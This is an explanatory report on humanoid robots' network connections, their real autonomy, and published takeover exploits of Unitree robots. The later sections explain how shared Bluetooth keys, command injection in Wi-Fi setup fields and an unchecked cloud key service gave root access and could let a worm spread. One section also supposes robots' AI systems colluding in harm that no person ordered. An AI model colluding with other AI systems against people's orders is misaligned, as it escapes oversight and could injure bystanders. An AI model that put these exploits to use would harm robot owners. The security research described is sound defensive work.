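# Connecting humanoid robots to the internet and to military command systems: the risks and the case for limits

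## What is connected, and what people fear

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two legs, two arms and hands. Companies in China and the United States build them for factories, laboratories and homes, and armies have begun to test them. Current models typically carry radios, microphones and speakers, and many stay connected to their makers' servers. Such a connection is a coupling, a link through which one system can send data or orders to another, so that a fault or an intruder in one can reach the other. Humanoids can have couplings to the internet, to military command systems and to the controls of power stations or water works. Whether governments and buyers should restrict those links depends a good deal on what passes over them.

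### The machine and its links

The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is a useful example because it is cheap for a humanoid robot and outsiders have taken one apart. Unitree lists a starting price of $13,500 before tax and shipping. The robot is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for about two hours on a battery. Depending on the version, 23 to 43 electric motors move its joints. It senses its surroundings with a depth camera and a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), and encoders measure the angle of each joint. Four microphones pick up speech, and a 5-watt speaker plays the replies. The robot also has an eight-core processor and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios. Unitree advertises over-the-air updates, which are new software it sends to the robot over the network.

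Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, opened up a G1 and mapped how it connects to a phone app and to cloud services, which are remote computers that the robot and the phone reach over the internet. In such systems, the owner's account with the maker often links the phone to the robot, so anyone with the password may be able to control the robot. He identified 22 background programs on the G1. The motion controller ran on the robot's own processor, while the programs that handle chat, updates and status reports kept connections open to outside servers. A robot can also send its maker or operator data about its state and surroundings, called telemetry. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that the G1 transmitted telemetry every 300 seconds without notifying the operator.

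Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure, has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams. Figure says a 10-gigabit wireless link lets the whole fleet upload terabytes of data for further training.

One humanoid may have half a dozen connections. A phone steers it, one server handles conversation, another installs software, a third collects reports, a data centre gathers training material, and anyone within earshot can talk to it. A rule that treats all of these as "the internet connection" will probably block too many of them or too few.

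### From a sentence to a movement

Figure's *Helix*, an announcement of February 2025, gives a fairly full account of the company's vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The model had two parts. A planner with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) took in a camera image, the robot's posture and the instruction, and condensed what mattered for the task into a single string of numbers, which it updated seven to nine times a second. A movement model with 80 million parameters combined that string with fresh images and set new targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

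Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes how the company extended the movement model to the whole body and added a balance controller beneath it. This third network has only 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. The announcement describes the planner as slow but gives no rate, so the rate below comes from the earlier version.

| Layer | What it works out | Cycles per second | Time per cycle |
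|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | What to do next, from images and words | 7–9 | about 110–140 milliseconds |
| Movement model | A target position for each joint | 200 | 5 milliseconds |
| Balance controller | Joint commands that keep the body upright | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |

One of Figure's instructions is "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". The planner converts the words and the view of the kitchen into a goal, the movement model converts the goal into steps and a reach, and the balance controller corrects the legs when the door pulls back on the arm. No layer needs the details of the one below.

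All of this is Figure's own description. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rates for Helix 02 and did not say how many attempts its film had taken. These omissions are a reason to doubt how well the layers perform, but less of a reason to doubt how they divide the work. Figure has since moved on to Helix 2.5. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), this version no longer starts from a ready-made vision-language model and instead learns from the company's own data on human behaviour.

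Autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task a robot does without a person steering it. Its opposite is teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls the robot movement by movement. The operator then replaces the planner and does much of the movement model's work, while the balance controller usually keeps running.

### Which layers need a network

Balance control, the fastest layer, runs on board the robot, largely because of network delay. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a network round trip of about 84 milliseconds from a test site in Singapore to a data centre in Mumbai, and about 20 milliseconds to servers beside a local 5G mobile network. A balance controller with a one-millisecond cycle would miss about 84 cycles waiting for a reply from Mumbai. Much smaller delays can also do damage. *SoK*,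 a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), cites an experiment in which microseconds of contention inside a small humanoid's own computer disrupted its balance loop, and the robot fell over.

For the planner, however, the same measurements favour the data centre over the robot's own computer. In a test by Yet and colleagues, vision-language models watched a two-and-a-half-minute video from a camera on a G1 and chose forward, left, right or stop for each frame. On a small computer of the kind that fits inside a robot, an answer took 4.7 to 5.4 seconds, in which time a robot walking at one metre a second would cover about five metres. The same models running in a data centre answered in a little over half a second, including network delay. Every cloud answer arrived within one second, but at most a third arrived within half a second. The test did not score whether the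 answers were right.

Figure's planner nevertheless runs inside the robot, several times a second. It uses one of the robot's two graphics processors, and the movement model uses the other. The planner's model is more than twice the size of the ones that took five seconds in Singapore. It outputs a string of numbers instead of writing an answer word by word, which probably explains part of the difference in speed, and better hardware may explain some of the rest. Running the planner remotely therefore looks like a choice about cost, weight and battery power, and a maker can put it in the robot instead.

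*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes that a response from the cloud describes the scene when the camera captured it, and the scene may have changed before the robot acts. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (2026) identifies two other drawbacks of relying on the cloud, dependence on the connection and a risk to privacy.

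Movement models can run on the robot or on a separate computer. *SENTINEL* (2025) ran its model on a desktop graphics card connected to a G1 by cable. The robot sent its posture to the card 50 times a second, and an onboard controller drove the motors at 200 cycles a second. While the card computed, the robot continued its last action. Any design like this needs a rule for what the robot does if the next action never arrives.

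The telecoms industry wants to move more of the work off the robot. *5G-Advanced Facilitates Multi-Robot Collaboration*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, promotes a private 5G system with delays under 10 milliseconds and 200 megabits a second of upload for each machine, partly so that robots can coordinate. Even a 10-millisecond delay lasts ten cycles of the robot's balance controller.

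A humanoid that loses its network connection should therefore normally stay standing. Whether it can still follow an instruction depends on the model, and a buyer may have trouble finding out before the network fails.

### The systems at the other end

A command system is the people, software and communications through which a military force receives information and issues orders. The closest everyday comparison is an ambulance control room, where calls come in and a dispatcher checks a map for free vehicles and sends one out. A robot that only sends pictures to such a room has a modest role, but if its pictures trigger dispatches automatically, it takes on part of the work of command.

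Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, waterworks and factories. It includes the controller that starts a pump when the level in a town's water tank drops, but not the computer that prints the water bills.

Critical infrastructure is the set of services whose loss would quickly endanger public safety or the economy, including the town's drinking water. Controllers run some of it, but they also run equipment that no town depends on, such as a bakery's oven. Critical infrastructure can also include small equipment, such as power inverters, the boxes that convert a solar panel's output into mains current. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), cited a government finding that foreign firms could switch off inverters through the devices' remote connections.

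### Takeover, collusion and spreading error

Public discussion tends to run three dangers together, because all of them end with many robots doing damage.

The fear that regulators name is takeover, in which an outsider gains control of somebody else's robots through a radio, a stolen password or a forged update. The government determination that the FCC published in July 2026 warned that hostile actors might "remotely commandeer the robots". A worm, malicious software that copies itself between machines without human help, could then spread the intrusion through a fleet. Surve and colleagues cite a study that found more than 100 robot systems open to the public internet, where a stranger could send basic movement commands without authentication. In 2025 they knew of no major public attack on humanoids, although researchers have demonstrated takeovers of Unitree's robots by radio and by speech.

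The AI systems in several robots could collude without any outsider, cooperating in some harm that no person ordered. This would require a channel between the robots and a shared disposition to use it badly, and only the channel is easy to document. In a February 2025 demonstration by Figure, two robots with identical networks put away groceries together, coordinating through prompts such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right". The prompts supplied the division of labour, so the demonstration is very little evidence of whether robots would form a plan of their own. It shows that ordinary language can serve as the channel, and two robots in one room can exchange sentences without an internet connection.

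An error can spread through many robots without anyone intending harm. Suppose a maker sends out an update that sets the limit on grip force too high. Every robot that installs it that day will start gripping too hard, whatever building it is in. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share a component, a key, a model or a server. Larger fleets make such failures worse, and Figure has designed its first production line to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. The survey by Surve and colleagues covers attacks that exploit the same kind of sharing. In one experiment it cites, a single malicious participant overloaded a cloud service that several robots shared. More than a third of the data packets were lost, the robots slowed to about five centimetres a second, and some crashed. An innocent bug in one participant's software could plausibly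 cause the same overload.

The defences against these failures differ more than their outcomes do. A digital signature lets a robot check that an update comes from its maker, so it blocks forgeries. It would not stop the faulty grip update, which the maker signed in good faith. Testing an update on ten robots before releasing it to ten thousand would probably catch the grip fault, but it would not stop an intruder with a stolen password. Neither measure would do much to prevent collusion.

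### No link, no authority, or conditions

The bluntest restriction is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside. An air-gapped humanoid must be updated by hand, if at all, and cannot use a remote planner or receive a remote order to stop. It may also still be open to attack. Surve and colleagues list experiments in which attackers controlled voice assistants with inaudible ultrasound or with a laser beam through a closed window. Those targets were not humanoids, but a robot that obeys speech has the same weakness, even with its Wi-Fi card removed.

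A milder restriction lets the link carry data but not commands. A humanoid inspecting a water works might send the control room a photograph of a gauge, while the pump controller ignores every message from the robot. This protects the pump well, since the controller accepts only a handful of fixed commands and an engineer can block them all. Protecting the robot in the same way is harder, because a vision-language-action model takes ordinary pictures and sentences as input, and text sent as data can make the robot move.

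Conditions leave the link in place and limit who may use it, or when. The condition may be the robot's origin. In July 2026 the United States put foreign-produced robots on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC will not authorise new models of listed equipment for sale, though the Department of War can grant exceptions. The condition may also be a certificate from a testing laboratory, or a human in the loop, which means that the machine may not take a given action until a person approves it. Origin rules address the fear that a foreign government could gain access to the robot through its maker, but not the risk of a faulty update from a domestic maker. Human approval is limited by the rates in the table above. A person can approve "open the valve", but not 200 sets of joint targets a second, so the value of the approval depends on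 how much the machine decides by itself afterwards.

### Four questions for any case

Reports of incidents often leave unclear which danger was at work and which restriction would have mattered. Four questions help to sort them.

1. Which systems did the link join? A robot and a phone make a different case from a robot and its maker's server, or a robot and a military network.
2. What could pass over it? This concerns capacity: a channel that could carry new software matters even if it has so far carried only battery readings.
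3. What happened? An attack on somebody's property, a demonstration in a laboratory and a warning about the future are different kinds of evidence.
4. What would a separation have changed? If the attacker came in through a distant server, perhaps everything. If the attacker stood beside the robot and spoke to it, cutting the internet connection would have changed nothing.

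## How much humanoid robots do on their own

In late 2026, humanoid robots can repeat a trained task, usually loading, sorting or carrying, for hours without a person steering them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the robots, which tend to publish how many parts a robot moved but not how often somebody had to step in. A robot that often needs help may have to get it over a network, so the missing figure matters when deciding whether to limit network connections.

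### Factories and warehouses

One of the fuller public records of humanoid robots at work comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's Figure 02 robots loaded sheet metal there during an 11-month deployment. There were two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). In each cycle, a robot took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres, and a conventional robot arm welded them. The robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

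The robots' total running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about 25 working weeks, so they seem to have worked full days for only about half of the 11 months. At three parts a cycle, they averaged one cycle every two and a half minutes of running time, while the job called for one every 84 seconds. They may have spent much of that time waiting for the welding line or may have been slow.

Figure aimed for more than 99% correct loads per shift and no interventions, meaning times when a person had to pause or reset the robot. Its account does not give the rates the robots achieved. Even at 99%, about 240 cycles a shift would result in two or three bad loads a day. The account also does not name the model that controlled the robots, so the pilot is poor evidence about Helix. BMW was satisfied with the work. Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that it showed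 humanoids could safely repeat precise steps under real production conditions.

In 2026 the newer Figure 03 started a harder job at the same plant, and this time Figure names Helix 02 as the model. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places each one in the correct slot of a trolley. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a demonstration and gives no hours or error rates. BMW said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that it was still validating the application and had no target number of robots to announce.

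Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports that the company's humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics firm GXO. Digit lifts totes on and off wheeled robots, loads them onto conveyors and stacks them, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Humanoids Watch, an anonymous industry tracker, noted in *Agility Robotics* in May 2026 that figures for Digit's uptime, interventions and cycle time were still not public.

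About a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, feed parts to machines at a Chinese bearing factory. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they handled more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%. A 2% failure rate would mean roughly 1,200 failed attempts. The number of parts suggests that the 1,000 hours are the total for all the robots, in which case each worked less than 100 hours that year on average. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, and a skilled worker about 15. When the robots first arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily, and engineers put them through about 15,000 practice grasps.

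Atlas, from the American company Boston Dynamics, is at an earlier stage. In a test at a Hyundai factory, it sorted roof racks largely without human help, according to heise online's *Atlas sorts car parts*. Hyundai, which owns most of Boston Dynamics, plans for Atlas to start sorting parts in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026).

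Figure made the boldest claim of unaided work in a May 2026 livestream, in which its Figure 03 robots turned packages so that their barcodes faced down on a conveyor belt. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, Figure said nobody was steering the robots remotely. OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots Sort 88,000 Packages in 72 Hours* reported that they handled a package about every three seconds and made all their decisions on board. Figure reported no failures during the first day, but it planned to continue until a robot broke down, so "failure" may have meant a breakdown rather than a package placed the wrong way up. If Figure's description is accurate, the run is still decent evidence that a humanoid can do one repetitive job for days without a remote operator.

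### Races and games

The organisers of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids in April 2026 told reporters that about 40% of the robots navigated the course autonomously and that people controlled the others remotely, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Factories rarely publish such figures. The 40% figure fits the registration figures in Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), where autonomous teams made up 38% of the field. The Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* put the share at nearly half, which looks too high.

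The race rules favoured autonomous robots by multiplying the time of any remotely controlled robot by 1.2 (Zhou, 2026, *Letter from China*). The first robot across the line, a remotely controlled machine from the phone maker Honor, took 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The penalty raised its time to almost 58 minutes, so an autonomous Honor robot won with a time of 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

A year earlier, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and only 6 of 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. In 2026 one robot still fell at the start, and another could not stop in time and hit a barrier. The course had slopes, 22 turns and more than ten kinds of terrain, so it was a real test of balance and navigation, but it did not require the robots to use their hands.

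The World Humanoid Robot Games followed in August, with 2,056 registered robots. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) states that robots had to complete all track and other competitive events fully autonomously, except the 100-metre and 400-metre hurdle races. This rule does not show how many robots managed without help. Robophilosophy's *The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), a blog report, describes the kickboxing robots as remotely controlled, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. It describes the tennis robots as autonomous but modest players.

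The winning time over 100 metres was 8.64 seconds, faster than any human has run. The robots still had trouble slowing down and stopping, and TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games wraps up in Beijing* (2026) reported that some fell apart on the track. In an office competition at the Games, many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper by themselves, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). These tasks are closer to ordinary work than sprinting is, though the teams knew in advance what their robots would have to do.

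### A language model and a robot dog

A robot's autonomy does not have to come from its maker. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tested how much a general model could help people program an unfamiliar robot. The test used a robot dog, not a humanoid.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first run, from August 2025. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, worked in two randomly assigned teams of four and had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program for steering the dog, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball on its own. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. It completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six, but neither team got its dog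 to fetch the ball autonomously.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest way to connect after reading false claims about it online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude. The experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day, and Anthropic acknowledges that its employees are unusually experienced with Claude and probably felt its absence more than other people would.

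Anthropic published a second run in June 2026, without human teams. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the programs by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

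The model still could not fetch the ball. It steered the dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control, whereas people with a hand controller had learned to nudge the ball home. The tasks also left out the low-level control of the dog's legs. The experiment is therefore evidence about connecting to a robot and directing it, and much less about physical skill. Some anecdotes suggest greater physical skill. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, but the article gives no success rate.

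For judging the risks of network links, how quickly the model connected to the robot probably matters more than its failure with the ball. In 2025, connecting to an unfamiliar robot took a team of capable engineers much of a day. Ten months later, a general model did it in minutes. So someone who can reach a robot's ports may be able to give it a better planner than the one its maker installed. A buyer who judges a robot harmless because its own software is weak is assuming that nobody will do this.

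### Falls, hands, batteries and data

Sceptics have good reasons to discount the films of robots doing somersaults. The market research firm Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot practises a routine thousands of times in simulation and can perform it beautifully, but falls over when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. The improvement between the two half-marathons suggests that falls on a known course have become much rarer, but it is weaker evidence of how robots would cope in a cluttered kitchen, where the obstacles change every day. Developers now add random hazards to their simulations, and some train robots in "world models", which generate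 scenes as a kind of interactive video.

The best robot hands now match human hands for dexterity, but not for touch. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, notes that people can easily find a single grain of sand by feel. Durability is also a problem. The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robots at BMW in 2025, so Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its new robot, Figure 03. This may well fix the fault, but the company has not yet published a comparable record for Figure 03.

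Battery life has improved enough to change how a factory would use humanoid robots. Automotive Logistics reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours on a charge, after which a second robot takes over while the first recharges. A bigger battery adds weight, which uses up some of the extra energy, so engineers cannot overcome limited battery life just by adding cells.

The dispute over training data bears most directly on connecting humanoid robots to networks. Language models learned from a vast stock of existing text, but there is no comparable stock of robot movements. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024, where people steer robots through tasks in mock rooms, including a whole convenience store. A company in San Francisco pays workers to wear sensors on the job. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, however, claims that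 eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough to teach the company's robots to handle packages. That claim covers only one task, so there could still be a shortage of data for training robots to do almost anything.

Many makers expect to close the gap with data from the robots they sell. AgiBot's head of European operations told Hindustan Times that more sales would bring in more data, and the head of a Californian robotics company estimated that a fleet of 10,000 robots could collect training material faster than YouTube gains videos. This only works if the robots send their recordings back, so a maker with weak software has a commercial reason to keep every robot connected, whether or not the customer needs the connection.

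### Remote operators

Homes are difficult for robots because no two are alike and owners have little patience for engineers. One solution is to let a person take over when the software fails. Hindustan Times explains that an operator can steer a robot through the difficult parts of a job, and the robot's model can learn from what the operator does. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, already charges $60 an hour to bring a humanoid to clean a customer's home. With remote operators, a company could offer such a service before its robots can work alone.

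The operators can be far away. Some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles, and the same arrangement could make humanoids affordable for work they do badly on their own. The link then carries live pictures from inside somebody's home to the operator and movement commands back to the robot. It has to be open, or ready to open, whenever the robot is working. If one operator oversees several robots, an intruder who gets into that operator's account may gain access to all of them.

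### Does limited autonomy make the fear empty?

When asked about runaway robots, Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics replied that anyone who saw how hard his engineers had to work on simple tasks would lose that worry about "sentience and rogue robots", as eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* reported. The record from factories mostly supports his premise that simple tasks are still hard for robots. Some need 15,000 practice grasps to hold a bearing, and robots that limited are not close to rebelling.

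An intruder who takes over a robot can make its decisions, so the robot does not need to be clever. The fastest robot in the half-marathon had a person at the controls and averaged more than seven metres a second. Atlas weighs about 90 kilograms, enough to injure someone even if the robot has no understanding of what it is doing.

Weak robots do limit an intruder in other ways. A hijacked robot still has clumsy hands and a short battery life, and delicate sabotage by remote control would probably take one skilled operator per robot unless the software were much better. Crude commands are easier to use on many robots at once. During the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog headed for the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched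 it off. A more autonomous robot might have stopped by itself. An intruder could send the same command to a whole fleet, and a maker could do so by accident with a faulty update.

Low autonomy also makes the link harder to give up. How much a robot loses without it depends on who is steering:

| Robot | Who steers | What stops if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 sorting packages | The model on board | Updates and data uploads, but not the sorting |
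| Remotely controlled half-marathon runner | A person | All steering |
| Home robot with a remote helper | The robot's software, with a person for the hard parts | The hard parts |
| Robot dog in Project Fetch | A program on a laptop | All programmed movement |

These links differ in length as well as importance. Zhou describes the operator of the fastest half-marathon robot following it in a golf cart, which a short-range connection allows without the internet. Anthropic's laptop was in the same room as the dog. Cutting either robot off from the internet would not have made it harder to steer into a table. The home robot's helper, however, may be on another continent. A ban on internet links would protect this robot from distant intruders more than it would the other two, but it would also remove the help that makes the robot useful. Its owner is therefore likely to resist the ban or switch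 the connection back on.

The fear that robots might decide on their own to act together does depend on autonomy. They would have to form a plan, divide the work and carry it out in unfamiliar places with nobody to help when something went wrong. The Games did require some teamwork, including in five-a-side football, which the robots had to play fully autonomously under the rules. Beijing Municipal Government's *Street Dance, Samba and More* explains that robots in the paired dances had to find each other's positions and keep in step without human control. The robots had to coordinate in both events, but people had chosen the game and the dance.

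Playter's argument is strongest against this fear, but it describes today's robots. Ilie and colleagues stress that Claude's progress with the robot dog came from general improvements to the model, not from any special work on robotics. Planning could therefore improve faster than the slow work on hands and grasping would suggest. The robots best able to act on a plan of their own would also need remote help the least, so their owners would lose much less by disconnecting them from the internet.

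## Unitree's robots and their takeover by radio and speech

The best-documented methods for taking over humanoids are for Unitree's robots. From September 2025 onwards, researchers published several ways to take full control of them, most starting from nearby, over Bluetooth, a local network or speech. Researchers also measured what Unitree's G1 sends back to the company. News stories often mix up the two findings, but the G1 sends this data even when nobody has attacked it.

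### The link home

Mayoral-Vilches, of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, monitored a G1's network traffic in September 2025. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot opened encrypted connections to two servers, which he says are in China. One carried reports on the robot's condition, and the other handled software updates and could also deliver commands to the robot. The robot reconnected by itself after a network failure, and a supervising program restarted the reporting program if somebody stopped it. He found no setting that let owners turn off the reports.

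He got around the encryption by reading the messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them. In ten minutes he captured several, each about 4.5 kilobytes. One gave the battery's charge (44%) and cell voltages, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joint motors, its memory use and a list of running programs. It contained no sound or pictures.

The robot could send much more. Its microphones feed a continuous internal audio stream, its camera records at 15 frames a second, and its software includes a component for streaming video through Amazon's cloud. It also builds three-dimensional maps of its surroundings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call these "surveillance channels" but acknowledge that they could not confirm such use from their limited inspection. Mayoral-Vilches is less careful in a longer, single-author report, which lists audio and visual data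 in its abstract among the things the robot transmits. The press shortened the finding, as in Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. That headline is fair for battery readings and joint angles, but many readers will take "data" to mean conversations and camera footage.

The amount of data matters because sound and video take up far more room than status reports. Mayoral-Vilches gives rates of 1.03 megabits a second to one server and 0.39 to the other. At the combined rate of 1.42 megabits a second, the robot would send about 15 gigabytes a day, enough for continuous low-resolution video. However, he also counts the bytes that the robot sent during the ten minutes, which were 187,378 to the first server and 27,301 to the second. At that rate, it would send about 31 megabytes a day, roughly 500 times less.

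The two figures cannot both be averages over the same ten minutes. The rates probably describe short bursts. Linux, the robot's operating system, keeps a "delivery rate" for each connection, which measures how fast data moves during transfers, and Mayoral-Vilches uses the same term. The byte counts average about three kilobits a second, less than a mobile phone call needs, so they do not support his reading of the rates as a sign of continuous, real-time monitoring.

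Ten minutes of traffic on two connections is not enough to rule out other transmissions. The G1's chat program has a third connection, to a different server, which could carry transcripts of conversations. The robot does not check that server's certificate, so someone on the network path could impersonate the server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the robot shares its audio, video and lidar streams unencrypted on the local network, where anyone connected could intercept them. For a company worried about the privacy of its meetings, an eavesdropper in the building may be a more immediate problem than the maker's servers.

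The update connection deserves more attention than the status reports, because new software could make the robot send video as well. Blocking that connection would also block security fixes.

Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI hacking agent on a G1 to look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The agent found a private key that any program on the robot could read, and it planned several attacks. The servers refused a login without credentials, and the team stopped before completing one with the key, so it never broke in. Alias Robotics developed the agent, which is a reason to be cautious about the report's conclusion that only AI can defend against such attacks. Still, a robot that holds working credentials for its maker's servers could help an intruder reach other robots.

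### One key for every robot

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, it affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include Makris and Finisterre, say the flaw also affected a third humanoid, the R1.

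The flaw was in how a new robot joins a Wi-Fi network. The owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio. The robot accepted these messages if the sender had encrypted them with the right key, but Unitree had built the same key into every unit. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could therefore send messages that the others would accept.

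The robot then passed the name and password to its operating system without checking whether they contained commands. An attacker could write a command into either field, and the robot would run it. The setup program had full administrator rights, known as root, so the attacker's command had them too. With root access, an intruder can install programs, listen through the microphones, change passwords and send orders to the motors.

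Either mistake would have done less damage alone. With a different key on each robot, an attacker would have had to obtain a new key for every robot. If the robot had checked its input, the shared key would still have let a stranger move it to a different Wi-Fi network, which is a nuisance and a privacy risk, but it would not have given the stranger root access.

Together, the two mistakes make a worm possible. An attacker's program on one robot can use its Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots nearby and repeat the attack. It already has the key, and it needs neither an internet connection nor a person to guide it. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to affect a whole robot product line. The disclosure is not evidence that such a worm has spread.

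How far such a worm would spread depends on how close the robots are to each other. The outbreak keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. A robot alone in a house would probably infect none unless its owner took it somewhere, while one in a warehouse or at a trade fair might infect every vulnerable robot there. Humanoids that work in groups are more exposed than the same number scattered across a city, even if none is online.

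UniPwn received four entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists their severity scores as 8.2, 7.3, 5.0 and 4.7 out of 10. Alias Robotics confirmed the flaw in its own assessment of the G1, but the discoverers co-wrote the resulting paper, so the check was not fully independent.

Unitree stopped answering Alias Robotics after a first exchange, according to Piacente (2026) in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*. After the disclosure, Unitree said in a LinkedIn post that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out.

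### Separate keys and an unguarded server

Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, described two more flaws, both in the Go2 robot dog. He and a fellow researcher split the cost of a robot and found them in seven days of work. The first, in version 1.1.7 of the robot's software, let an attacker without a password run code as root through its internal messaging system. The second, in version 1.1.11, let an attacker reach the same part of the software through altered data in the owner's phone app. This suggests that closing one route had left the underlying component exposed.

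*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months working on the G1. On 27 August 2026 he published UniBLEed, which describes two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a version of the robot for developers. Both require the attacker to be close to the robot, according to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026). In one, the attacker connects by network cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point and exploits a fault in the chat program. In the other, the attacker first connects over Bluetooth.

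By this time, each robot evidently had its own Bluetooth key, which should have blocked the UniPwn attack. But Unitree's cloud service gave out a robot's key without checking that the requester owned it, as Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) explains. Any registered user could get the key with just the robot's serial number, according to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*. Laflamme used the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, then exploited further programming errors to get root access.

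He reproduced the flaws on four robots running software versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. He also showed that one G1 could attack another automatically, though he tested this on only two robots in the same room. Such a worm would have been harder to run than one based on UniPwn because it needed a different key for each robot. It would have had to request each key from Unitree's server or carry a list collected in advance. An internet connection would therefore have helped it spread, even though each infection would have happened over Bluetooth.

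In July 2026 Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service. The fix protects most owners and did not require them to install anything. An attacker now needs access to the owner's account or a key obtained before the fix, and such a key still works unless Unitree changes it.

It is less certain whether the flaws inside the robot have been fixed. Fakti.bg reports that Unitree paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward and has released initial software updates. But according to Хакер, Laflamme said Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems and had not announced whether any public version included them. The Hacker News could not verify a fixed version in any Unitree guidance it could access (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Both accounts may be true, but an owner who installs the latest update still has no official confirmation that it fixes these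 two flaws. It is also unclear whether Unitree's other models have them (SC Media, *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*).

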